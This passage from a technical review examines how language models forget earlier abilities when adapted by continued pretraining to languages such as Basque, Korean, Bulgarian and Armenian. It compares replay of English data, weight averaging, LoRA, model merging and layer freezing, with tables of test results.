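Their experiments used image classifiers. Averaged over ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs, full fine-tuning did better than training the head alone on familiar images (85% against 83%) but worse on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%). Training the head first and then the whole network gave 86% on familiar images and 69% on unfamiliar ones. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning did better than training the head alone even on unfamiliar images, presumably because the features still had room to improve.

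### How well the argument carries over to language models

Continued pretraining doesn't meet all of these conditions, because the model keeps its trained output layer instead of starting with a random one. The argument applies more directly when a developer adds a new output head, for example to sort complaints by subject. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to fine-tuned language models and finds that training the head first reduces the change in features, as the theory predicts.

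The linear model also predicts that features for unseen directions don't move at all, which has held up less well. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which features changed about as much for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones on average, and more on one dataset. In a deep network, every input passes through shared weights, so an update for one input usually affects the others too. The practical lesson that narrow data can damage good features agrees with Behnia and colleagues' experiment on artificial facts, but the exact mechanism in the two-part model probably doesn't fully explain what happens in a language model.

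In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. If freezing a group reduced the forgetting of English and code, changes to that group had caused some of it.

Much of the forgetting was in the output embeddings, the weights of the output layer, which contain one list of numbers for each possible next token. Freezing the embeddings with the smallest gradients, mostly those of tokens that rarely occur in the Korean text, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six models and did not slow the learning of Korean. The sixth model, the smallest, had collapsed completely at its normal learning rate. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference.

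Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all others in proportion to their probability. An ordinary English word almost never comes next in Korean text, so training on Korean repeatedly lowers its score by a very small amount. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients that always point in the same direction still produce full-sized steps.

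Before continued training, a developer can estimate the risk of forgetting by counting tokens. Han and colleagues measured the share of positions in the old kind of text where the correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. For a 410-million-parameter model, the share was 34% for a mathematics corpus, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Loss on the old kind of text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 per token respectively. The three corpora ranked in the same order in all three models tested, but the count predicted poorly which of two different models would forget more.

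Output embeddings can't explain everything, since half or more of the forgetting was usually elsewhere. It also wasn't possible to undo the damage just by editing the drifted embeddings after training, which recovered less than 5% of the loss. (A change to the optimiser that exploits this finding belongs with the other preservation methods.)

### Basque with and without English

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) report the best-known experiment on a single language in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. Developers who adapt a model to a new language often mix some English into the local text, usually to preserve the model's English. Elhady and colleagues studied how this English affects the model's abilities in the new language.

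They started mainly from Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data contained less than 0.005% each of Basque and Arabic, and 0.03% Indonesian. For each language they had about 4.6 billion tokens of local text. They trained one version of the model on local text alone and the other on 80% local text and 20% English from the Pile, the varied corpus that SILO's reference model was trained on. Every run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 10.5 billion tokens, so the models went through the Basque text roughly twice.

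Three measurements followed. The first was perplexity on held-out text from the same local corpus. The second was accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions written in the local language, with a few solved questions in the prompt. The third was a new test called Copain, which measures in-context learning using hardly any language. A prompt might give 40 as the answer for "12, 40, 7" and 31 for "31, 5, 18", then show a third list. The model has to infer that the answer is the largest number. Other tasks ask for the smallest or middle number, the only odd or even one, or the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet.

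| Base model and language | Perplexity with / without English | Exam accuracy before | With English | Without | Copain before | With English | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 27.43 | 34.14 | 28.89 | 44.67 | 43.43 | 20.12 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 29.52 | 42.52 | 35.20 | 49.23 | 47.80 | 29.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.31 | 55.75 | 54.84 | 41.32 | 42.04 | 41.19 |
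| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 42.22 | 49.39 | 45.95 | 51.90 | 50.23 | 43.59 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.45 | 34.34 | 32.67 | 44.67 | 32.60 | 23.80 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 26.65 | 30.79 | 26.92 | 44.67 | 30.79 | 27.34 |

Both versions of Llama 2 7B became much better at predicting Basque, with perplexity falling from 23.64 to 3.35 when the training data included English and to 3.58 when it did not. These figures alone would give a developer little reason to include English. Across all six comparisons, the version with English had the lower perplexity in three and the version without it in the other three. But the version with English did better on exams in the local language in every comparison, despite training on less local text.

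The exam questions have options labelled A to D, so guessing would score about 25%. Training on Basque alone left Llama 2 7B only about four points above that. Its Copain score of 20.12 is lower than the roughly 31% it would get by repeating a random item from the list. The Basque-only model often failed to repeat any item from the list, although the numbers and letters were unrelated to Basque.

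By the same standard, including English did little to protect in-context learning in Arabic and Indonesian. The mixed versions scored 32.60 and 30.79, hardly better than picking from the list at random. Elhady and colleagues acknowledge that including English doesn't work in every case.

A small extra test on school mathematics in Basque followed the same pattern. Llama 2 7B solved 2.40% of the problems before adaptation, 9.60% after training that included English and 1.86% after training that didn't. The scores are very low, but the model had to write out its answers, so the problem isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

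The experiment doesn't show whether in-context learning survived because the added text was in English or because it was varied. The Pile includes code, forum posts and scientific papers, some of which resemble lists of worked examples far more than a Basque news article does. Mixing in only English news, or varied text in a third language, could show which explanation is right.

### The first steps of training

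Llama 2 7B's Copain score fell to nearly zero within the first few steps of training on Basque alone, then recovered slowly and only partly. When the training data also included English, the score slipped a little over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed level. The two runs had almost identical perplexity curves.

Exam accuracy revealed the problem late, when the version with English suddenly gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, a gain the Basque-only version never made. Elhady and colleagues therefore also measured the perplexity of the answer letters, separately for right and wrong answers. In the Basque-only version, both rose sharply in the first few steps, so the model had become less likely to produce any of the letters the prompt called for. In the version with English, only the wrong answers became less likely.

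This is a robustness gap because the two versions fit held-out Basque text about equally well, but the Basque-only version does much worse on exam prompts with solved examples, an unfamiliar format.

The weights also moved much further when the training data included no English. At step 100 they were seven times as far from the original model as the mixed version's weights, and at step 1,000 they were 15 times as far. Elhady and colleagues report that the Basque-only weights moved more in the first 10 steps than the mixed version's did in the entire run. This is puzzling, because the learning rate rose to its full value over the first 1,000 steps and should have been very low at step 10.

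They suggest that an abrupt switch of language pushes the weights into a region where the model predicts Basque well but has lost in-context learning, and that English makes the switch more gradual. To test this, they tried three other ways to limit how far the weights moved.

### An early dose of English, averaging and LoRA

The simplest remedy was to include English for the first 1,000 steps and then drop it. In Basque, Llama 2 7B scored 35.12 on the exams and 42.94 on Copain, about the same as with English throughout. In Arabic, the model scored higher on Copain than with English throughout (39.66 against 32.60), while in Indonesian it scored slightly lower on the exams. These results support the idea that the first steps matter most.

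The second remedy needs no English. An exponential moving average repeatedly pulls the weights back towards an earlier state:

new weights = 0.92 × earlier weights + 0.08 × weights after the latest update

With Basque alone, this brought Llama 2 7B to 34.89 on the exams and 42.66 on Copain. Its perplexity was 2.98, better than either ordinary version's. The results depended on how often the averaging took place. Averaging at every step worked for Basque and Indonesian, and averaging at every tenth step worked for Arabic.

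This explanation has a problem. If the averaging happens after every step, the formula keeps 8% of each update, which should be equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 12.5. But when Elhady and colleagues divided the learning rate by 10 in preliminary runs, perplexity stayed at 8.29, exam accuracy at 27.42 and Copain at 29.43. The formula may omit a detail of the averaging, so a developer would want to reproduce the averaging result before relying on it.

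LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, kept the model close to its starting point and preserved a Copain score of 39.61. But exam accuracy reached only 28.03, no better than with ordinary Basque-only training. Although the model could still learn from examples and its perplexity on Basque text had fallen to 3.68, it had not become much better at answering questions in Basque.

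### Lost abilities and hidden ones

A model that scores low on a task after adaptation may still have the ability in its weights. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language with several interchangeable ways to express the same thing, then continued training on text that used only some of these expressions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expressions, but for much longer they could still interpret one that appeared earlier in a sequence.

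Training on text that omits an expression steadily lowers the probability that the model will produce it. The model's internal representation of the expression is under no such steady pressure and degrades through random noise in the weight updates. At a tenth of the learning rate, the drop in probability therefore takes about ten times as many steps, while the degradation of the representation takes about a hundred times as many.

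Luo and colleagues found a similar delay with real languages. They pretrained a small model on English and French and then continued with English alone. Its French output stopped well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. The model recovered its French immediately if French text returned before then, but relearned it much less easily if the text returned later. English and Turkish gave a similar result.

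Some of Llama 2's in-context learning ability may have been hidden in this way. Its Copain score recovered from near zero to 20.12 during training on Basque text alone, which as far as anyone knows contained no lists of numbers. But 10,000 steps is also long enough for the model to have actually lost some of the ability. Briefly training the finished Basque model on English would help distinguish the two, since a quick recovery would mean that most of the ability was still there.

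### What changes with newer base models

After Basque-only training, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.91 points lower on the exams and 0.85 lower on Copain than the mixed version. Elhady and colleagues attribute this to the model's better initial Basque, which makes the change of language less abrupt. A developer in 2026 will probably start from a model that already handles Basque or Norwegian fairly well, so the danger for those languages is smaller than Llama 2's collapse suggests.

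Yet Gemma 2 9B started with almost the same exam accuracy as Llama 3.1, 42.22 against 42.31, and a similar perplexity. When trained without English, it fell 3.44 points behind on the exams and 6.64 on Copain. Knowledge of the target language therefore can't be the only thing that protects a model. Models may also lack that knowledge for a language like Dhao, which even Gemini 2.5 Flash could not translate unaided. A modern model trained on such a language could be in much the same position as Llama 2 was with Basque.

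In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained one version of the newer Gemma 3 4B jointly on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages, including English, and each of five others on 5 billion tokens from a single language family. The joint version's average perplexity on its training languages improved from 10.19 to 7.20, but its accuracy on a reading comprehension test in those languages fell from 69.9% to 60.2%. English made up about 3% of its training text, much less than in the Basque experiment.

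The single-family versions averaged 69.6% on the same test, with a perplexity of 7.30. Four of the five had no English, and none lost a full point. The joint version also trained on five times as many tokens and followed a different schedule, so the gap between it and the single-family versions may not be due to the number of languages.

Gemma's accuracy fell by about 12 points in the Romance and Germanic languages, where it had been strongest, and by less than 7 in the Indic languages, where it had been weakest, so a strong start doesn't seem to have protected a language. Translation improved from 33.3 to 53.7 on a scale that counts matching characters, and a developer who tested only translation and perplexity would have considered the training a success. On related languages outside the training data, the joint version's perplexity got worse in all five families.

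Developers still take precautions with current models. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew model whose training mixture was one-quarter English, partly so that the model could apply reasoning from English text to Hebrew. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, cites the finding that leaving out English can harm performance in the target language without a visible change in perplexity. *Enemray* (2026) describes an adaptation of Gemma 4 to Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania. The developers separated language training from instruction training to protect the model's existing abilities.

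English also serves as a safeguard in the Norwegian preview model, but it makes up only about 5% of the training mixture, a quarter of the share in the Basque experiment. Much of that English is code and mathematics, which may help more than ordinary prose. Before continued pretraining, Gemma 4 probably also knew Norwegian far better than Llama 2 knew Basque. A Copain test before and after continued pretraining would take little compute and would show whether 5% was enough.

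### Translation between languages that never met in training

Fine-tuning on translations can damage a model's ability to translate between language pairs outside the training data. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, studied when this happens. They fine-tuned models on translations between English and a few other languages, then tested three cases: a new source language, a new target language, and a new pairing of two languages that had each appeared only with English.

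The new pairing was often the hardest, even though the model had practised both languages. If every German sentence in training has an English translation, the model can learn that German input calls for English output. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on 117,000 sentence pairs with instructions in English, the share of its outputs in the requested language fell from 85.1% to 22.1% for new pairings. Its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell from 63.8 to 57.2.

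Liu and Niehues then repeated the fine-tuning with each instruction written in the target language, so that a request for a Czech translation was in Czech. The model produced the right language in 82.0% of cases and COMET rose to 70.9, better than before any fine-tuning. The change did not affect performance on the trained pairs. The original drop thus came mostly from a misleading pattern in the training data, which changing the language of the instructions could largely remove.

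Larger models forgot less. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 retained far more than the half-billion-parameter version, and the same was true of the two sizes of M2M-124, a dedicated translation model. Forgetting increased with more fine-tuning data. Scores for unseen translations hardly changed with 12,000 sentences per language pair, but losses appeared at 120,000 and became severe at 1.2 million, even though all the sentences came from the same collection.

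How much a model forgets also depends on how the user specifies the target language. M2M-124 uses a special token for each language, and after fine-tuning on 54 million sentence pairs it could hardly translate into languages whose tokens were absent from that data. Qwen, which takes an ordinary instruction, lost much less. When Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the small Qwen model with special tokens instead, its average score for unseen target languages fell from 64.0 to 60.9, whereas fine-tuning with instructions raised it to 65.3.

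LoRA gave no clear protection here, unlike in the Basque experiment, and caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Liu and Niehues suspect that LoRA helps more when the new task is very different from what the model already does, and these models could already translate. A training objective that pulls the internal representations of a sentence and its translation together was more useful. For the smallest M2M-124 model, it turned a loss of 7.5 points on new pairings into a gain, but it did not fix translation into languages with unseen tokens.

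Most translation data for smaller languages has English on one side, so a national model trained on it could easily learn to answer in English when asked for another language. For example, a model fine-tuned on Norwegian–English and Ukrainian–English translations might reply in English when a Ukrainian tenant asks for a letter in Norwegian. Tests that always pair a language with English would miss the problem.

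## Methods for keeping the broad model's abilities

In Elhady and colleagues' experiment, mixing English into the Basque text protected Llama 2's in-context learning. Developers can also restrict which weights change during adaptation, or combine the weights of several models afterwards. Most of these methods make the model learn less of the new language, and some need data or computation that a small project may not have.

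### Replay and the choice of its share

Replay mixes data similar to the model's original training data into the local corpus. Training still changes all the weights, but a change that makes the model worse at English or code raises the loss on the replayed text, so later updates counteract it.

Replayed text takes the place of local text in training. If a model trains on 100 billion tokens and 25% of them are replayed, only 75 billion are in the new language. This matters less if the developer has only 10 billion distinct tokens of that language, because replay then reduces the number of passes over the same text from 10 to 7.5.

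*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that raising the replay share from 0% to 50% during training on medical text made the model forget less but also adapt less. Training loss fell from about 2.10 to 1.47 because general text is easier for the model than medical text. A developer who chose the share with the lowest training loss would therefore get the model that adapted least to medical text.

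It is harder to judge from test scores how much replay hinders learning a new language. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports German training with replay shares from 0% to 50%. Average accuracy on four German tests stayed between 24.8% and 25.4%, but the model had scored 24.4% before the German training, so these tests could hardly detect any learning. Only the German version of HellaSwag showed a clear gain, from 27.1% to 31.2% without replay and 30.9% with 50% replay.

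Developers can't assume that another project's share of replayed data will suit their own. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) warns that the best mixture may change with model size, training budget and the amount of repetition. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), more replay lowered the average loss over three tasks at all four model sizes tested. In the one-billion-parameter model, however, a 50% replay share raised the loss on one task from 2.00 to 2.33.

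The share can also follow from what the model is forgetting. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, draw candidate texts from both the new corpus and the old data before each training step, and score each one:

score of a new text = current loss − loss of a specialist model

score of an old text = current loss − loss of the original model

The specialist is a copy of the original model trained only on the new corpus. A new text scores high if the model still has a lot to learn from it, and an old text scores high if the model has become worse at it. The model then trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidates.

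Suppose the current model's loss on a German article is 2.4 and the specialist's is 2.1. The article scores 0.3, the difference between the two. A page of English mathematics whose loss has risen from 1.3 to 1.7 during adaptation scores 0.4, so it gets a place before the German article. An English news story whose loss has stayed at 2.0 since the start scores zero.

Thede and colleagues tested this on Nemotron, a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model whose original training data they could use. After training on legal text, the model's loss on general text had risen by 0.071, compared with 0.125 when the replay share was fixed at 10%. The model learned the legal text equally well in both cases. In training on German, the replay share settled at 24%, and the method replayed more of the subjects that the model was forgetting.

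This saves the developer from trying many shares, but the specialist needs its own training run. The model must also score twice as many texts as it trains on.

### Replay when the original data is secret

Most developers of open models don't publish their training data, so replay has to use a substitute for it. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, compared two substitutes while adapting Mistral 7B to Bulgarian. One was 10 billion tokens of English web pages. The other was 17 billion tokens of more varied text, about half of it web pages and the rest Wikipedia, code and instructions paired with responses.

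| Mistral 7B | Average on Bulgarian tests | Average on English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 43.1 | 59.8 |
| Adapted, web pages as replay | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Adapted, varied replay | 52.2 | 62.0 |

With only web pages as replay, training on more than 80 billion tokens of Bulgarian text raised the Bulgarian score by just 0.6 points. The scores rose at first, then dropped as the model forgot its general abilities. So a poor replay mixture can hurt a model in the new language too. The varied mixture may have done better partly because it was larger and partly because instructions made up about 15% of it, giving the model practice at answering questions.

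A model can also write its own replay text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 1B nothing but the marker that opens a document. Although its developers had already turned it into a chat model, it produced text like its pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, a piece about Cinderella and some Python code. Marek and colleagues then used these samples in a penalty:

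total loss = loss on new text + λ · KL(original model ‖ model in training)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on the replay text, and λ sets its strength. This term penalizes the model for changing its old predictions, whereas ordinary replay trains it to predict the replay text itself.

This difference matters when the replay text is a poor substitute for the original data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tested its general knowledge before and after. With the penalty, both the model's own samples and text from another model's public corpus almost eliminated forgetting. Ordinary replay of that corpus caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn two new kinds of text.

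The varied substitute worked well with ordinary replay in Bulgarian, so the Verilog result isn't a general rule. The penalty looks safer when a developer can only guess what the base model trained on, but it also requires running the original model on the replay text.

Because Qwen 3.5 9B's data is unpublished, Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data instead. In German, on-demand replay reduced forgetting on general tasks by 43% compared with no replay. Its advantage over fixed replay shares was smaller on these tasks than on general text, probably because the substitute data didn't match Qwen's abilities closely enough.

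Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pretrained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then taught both Spanish. The first improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, while the second lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this trade-off could affect a project that picks a very small base model to save money.

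### LoRA

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is usually small. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, while B and A with a rank of 16 together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training only B and A saves a lot of memory and limits how W can change.

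Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, measured the trade-off by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics. After training on code, the fully trained model solved 26.3% of programming problems and scored 54.5% on general tests. The LoRA model, even with a high rank of 256, solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%, so it learned less but kept more of its general ability. After training on mathematics, the LoRA model solved 20.3% of school problems and the fully trained model 29.3%, but both scored about 61% on the general tests, so LoRA reduced learning without noticeably reducing forgetting.

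Full training produced weight changes with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. Learning a language may need high-rank changes too. When Alexandrov and colleagues adapted Llama 3 8B on a reduced Bulgarian corpus, full training raised the average Bulgarian test score by 7.6 points, while LoRA raised it by 1.2. English loss rose by 0.051 with full training and 0.017 with LoRA. They did not search widely for good LoRA settings, so these results probably understate what LoRA can do.

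*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but that some choices of learning rate and scaling make it forget more at the same accuracy. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared the two methods over a range of learning rates instead of only the one that learned the new task best. For every LoRA result on a small GPT-2 model, they found a full fine-tuning run that learned at least as much and forgot less. They found the same pattern with Llama 2 7B on mathematics.

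Neither study tested a new language, but their results suggest that a developer who can run full training should try it at a lower learning rate before choosing LoRA to prevent forgetting. LoRA still needs much less memory, which may be reason enough for a small team to choose it.

### Interpolating between two models

Model merging combines finished models without training on any more data. In the simplest case, a developer has the original weights θ₀ and the adapted weights θ₁, and mixes them:

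θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the adapted one. The calculation is the same for every weight, so an invented model with a single weight θ can show the effect. Suppose θ is 0.2 before adaptation to Norwegian and 0.6 afterwards. English loss is 2.00 + 1.25(θ − 0.2)², and Norwegian loss is 1.50 + 3.75(θ − 0.6)².

| α | Weight | English loss | Norwegian loss |
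|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.05 | 1.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.11 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.20 | 1.50 |

A mixture halfway between the models keeps three quarters of the improvement in Norwegian and only a quarter of the damage to English. This works because both losses are bowl-shaped, so a small step away from the lowest point raises the loss only slightly. The loss of a real network may have a ridge between two models, in which case the mixture could be worse than either.

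Merging needs no original data, and a developer can try many values of the merging weight α in an afternoon. But Thede and colleagues found that replay gave a better compromise between learning and forgetting. When they merged an original model with one adapted without replay, the merged model learned the new text better than a model trained with on-demand replay, but forgot substantially more.

Merging can also transfer instruction-following. Companies often publish both a base model and a chat version of it. The difference between their weights represents what instruction tuning changed, and a developer can add it to a base model adapted to the local language:

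θ = θ_adapted + (θ_chat − θ_base)

One method adds the difference between the chat version's weights and the base model's weights to the weights of the adapted model. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model, 0.25 in the chat version and 0.60 in the adapted model, the result is 0.65. This could help in a language with few written instructions to train on. The method assumes that each weight still has roughly the same function after adaptation, which becomes less likely the longer the adaptation lasts. It also gives no values for tokens the developer has added to the vocabulary. The developer would have to test whether the combined model still follows instructions, and in which language it answers.

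### Branch-and-merge training

Alexandrov and colleagues merge repeatedly during training instead of once at the end. Their branch-and-merge method works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into slices.
2. Make two copies of the current model and train each on a different slice.
3. Average the weights of the two copies.
4. Use the result as the starting point for the next two slices, and continue until all the data has been used.

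Each copy's weights change partly because of what the slices have in common and partly by chance. Averaging two copies keeps the common part and reduces the random part by a factor of about √2. The merged model also stays closer to the original, and the total amount of training stays the same.

For Bulgarian, they used eight slices with about 82 billion tokens of Bulgarian and 17 billion of the varied replay mixture. Some slices had much more replay than others. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

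| Method | Average on Bulgarian tests | Average on English tests | Bulgarian loss | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.2 | 63.9 | 1.695 | 2.042 |
| Ordinary training | 53.1 | 64.8 | 1.018 | 2.138 |
| Half the learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 1.055 | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 1.061 | 2.097 |

Branch-and-merge cut the rise in English loss from 0.096 to 0.055 and still gave the best Bulgarian test scores. However, halving the learning rate produced almost the same losses in both languages. Branch-and-merge's advantage over that simpler method was test averages 0.8 and 1.2 points higher, which is a modest gain for the added complexity.

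In the German experiment, which used only web pages as replay data, branch-and-merge raised the average score on German tests from 53.5 to 54.2 and on English tests from 60.8 to 61.8. The original model had scored 63.9 on the English tests, so merging recovered only about a third of the loss.

Merging was more useful for instruction tuning. Alexandrov and colleagues trained one copy of the Bulgarian model mainly on Bulgarian instructions and another on English ones, then merged them. The merged model scored 57.0 in Bulgarian and 70.0 in English, compared with 56.0 and 67.7 for a model trained on all the instructions together.

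### Protecting particular layers

In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins compared several of these methods on 22 languages that were missing from the new training data but related to the languages in it, including Norwegian, Urdu and Māori. They tested the joint version of Gemma 3 4B and the five single-family versions (Slavic, Germanic, Indic, Austronesian and Romance). Google hasn't published the mix of languages in Gemma's training data, so the original model may have been trained on these languages.

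To locate the damage, the researchers restored six of the joint model's 34 layers at a time to their original weights. Restoring layers 10 to 15 raised reading comprehension by 5.9 points but lowered translation by 3.5. Restoring layers 5 to 10 improved both, by 4.1 and 0.75 points. Restoring layers 27 to 32 hardly changed reading comprehension but lowered translation by 18.5 points, so late layers seem to matter mainly for producing text in the right language.

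Ahuja and Blevins tested three ways of protecting reading ability, all applied to layers 10 to 15. The first restores the layers' original weights after training, the second freezes the layers throughout, and the third lets them change but adds a penalty to the loss of 0.05 times the squared distance from their original weights. Ahuja and Blevins also averaged the weights of the five family versions into a single model. Reading scores are percentages, and held-out perplexities are averages of the five family figures.

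| Version of Gemma 3 4B | Perplexity, trained languages | Reading, trained languages | Perplexity, held-out languages | Reading, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.19 | 69.9 | 9.37 | 65.2 |
| Joint | 7.20 | 60.2 | 14.55 | 53.0 |
| Joint, layers restored | 7.55 | 66.1 | 14.53 | 58.2 |
| Family | 7.30 | 69.6 | 12.58 | 62.6 |
| Family, layers restored | 7.62 | 71.2 | 11.87 | 63.6 |
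| Family, layers frozen | 7.56 | 71.1 | 12.47 | 63.6 |
| Family, layers penalised | 7.58 | 71.3 | 12.43 | 63.8 |
| Average of the five family versions | 9.06 | 71.1 | 9.22 | 64.7 |

On the trained languages, all three methods of protecting the layers raised the family versions' reading scores above the original model's, with only slightly worse perplexity. On the held-out languages, the methods recovered only about one point in reading, and none reached the original model's score. A developer who tested only the trained languages would have missed this shortfall.

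The largest damage was in the Austronesian family. Training on Indonesian, Javanese, Samoan and three other languages doubled the perplexity on held-out languages from the same family, from 14.0 to 28.4. Freezing layers 10 to 15 lowered it only to 27.7, while averaging the weights of the five models, each trained on one family, lowered it to 14.2. The average contains only a fifth of each family's weight changes, so it stays close to the original model. For the same reason, it learned much less about the trained languages, with a perplexity of 9.06 instead of 7.30.

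Different methods worked best for translation. On the trained languages, restoring layers 5 to 10 raised the joint version's score from 53.7 to 54.7. The family versions averaged only 44.1. Freezing or penalising the same layers slightly lowered the family versions' scores, but restoring those layers after training raised them. On held-out languages, the joint version's score for translation into English rose from 31.8 to 51.3, while its score for translation out of English barely changed, from 34.4 to 34.6.

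Some of these gains may have little to do with language. The original Gemma scored 35.5 for Samoan translation and only 19.1 for Indonesian, even though its Indonesian is almost certainly better. It probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring couldn't use, and further training corrected this. Further training had the opposite effect on the Austronesian version, which returned nothing for 57.5% of sentences. Restoring its layers 27 to 32 reduced that to 7.0% but raised perplexity from 6.75 to 7.95.

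Developers could protect a still smaller part of the model, such as the output embeddings of rare tokens, which Han and colleagues froze in their Korean experiment. They could also change the Adam optimiser so that these embeddings' tiny gradients no longer produce full-sized steps.

### An Armenian model

For *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) had 4.37 million Armenian news documents from 19 outlets, about 3.3 billion tokens, but almost no Armenian text that explained mathematics or science. This is a typical problem for a smaller language. They therefore translated 373,000 English problems, most with worked solutions, using placeholders to protect the numbers and formulas. Another model then solved each translated problem, and they normally kept the problem only if the answer matched the original.

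They adapted Gemma 4 E4B, one of Google's smaller models, on 10 billion tokens. The final mixture was 69% Armenian news, 6% translated problems and their English originals, 20% English web text and 5% code. For comparison, they trained versions in which news took the place of the problems. Every version had the same 25% of replay. These are accuracies in percent on Armenian tests:

| Test | Original Gemma 4 | News, high learning rate | News, low learning rate | News and problems, low learning rate |
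|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 61.9 | 40.7 | 55.0 | 71.6 |
| Regional exam questions | 41.6 | 33.5 | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Translated exam questions | 34.3 | 27.2 | 31.0 | 33.7 |

Training on news alone made the model slightly more grammatical but much worse at reading, despite the replay. Lowering the learning rate to about a third of its value recovered two thirds of the reading loss. Replacing news with problems in 6% of the mixture then raised the reading score by another 16.6 points, to well above the original model's. Like the versions trained on news alone, HyGPT, an earlier Armenian model adapted from Gemma 2, had better grammar than its base model but scored 17.1 points lower on reading.

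The translated problems give the model both knowledge and practice at answering questions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. On one question-answering test that requires a strict answer format, accuracy rose from 4% to 92%, and most of that gain must come from learning the format. The reading test in the table compares the probabilities of the answers, so it depends less on format, but practice with questions may have helped there too. Each result comes from a single training run.

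The clearest measured loss was in labelling words by part of speech, where accuracy fell from 18% to 1%. Both of the project's test collections are in Armenian, so they don't measure whether Gemma kept its English or programming ability.

The team kept Gemma's tokenizer after a trial with a smaller Gemma model. Training on 2 billion tokens lowered the loss on Armenian from 0.448 to 0.387 bits per byte, but when the team added 8,000 Armenian tokens to the vocabulary, the loss ended at 0.628. Adding tokens doesn't always do this much harm. The Bulgarian project added 6,000 to Mistral's vocabulary and lost only about half a point on Bulgarian tests.

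### Keeping mathematical reasoning

A national model should be able to reason in the local language, and both projects tested this with school mathematics. In the Bulgarian project, after ordinary training with varied replay, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 72.0% on English word problems but fell from 71.6% to 63.8% on trivia questions. The average English score rose because the gain in mathematics outweighed the drop in trivia.

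The gain came partly from the choice of replay data. The mixture included MetaMathQA, which consists partly of rewritten training problems from the same source as the test. When Alexandrov and colleagues adapted Llama 3 to German with only web pages as replay, accuracy on the English test problems fell from 48.0% to 41.2%. With branch-and-merge, it fell only to 44.7%. Merging thus prevented about half of the loss, while replaying worked problems helped far more.

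Reasoning in the new language followed the same pattern. Training on a corpus that included translated problems raised Llama 3's accuracy on Bulgarian word problems from 37.0% to 54.8% with ordinary training and to 59.4% with branch-and-merge. In Armenian, training on news cut a model's score on a national mathematics exam from 1.75 points to 0.25. Adding about 110,000 translated problems brought it back to 1.75, and drawing on the full 373,000 raised it to 2.75.

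Adding more problems didn't help on every test. On a harder set of about 1,000 questions from many subjects, the original Gemma scored 15.4%, the news version 8.7%, the version with 110,000 problems 25.1%, and the version with all the problems 15.1%. The last two versions differ in subject mix as well as quantity, since the smaller collection was split evenly between science and mathematics and the larger one was mostly science.

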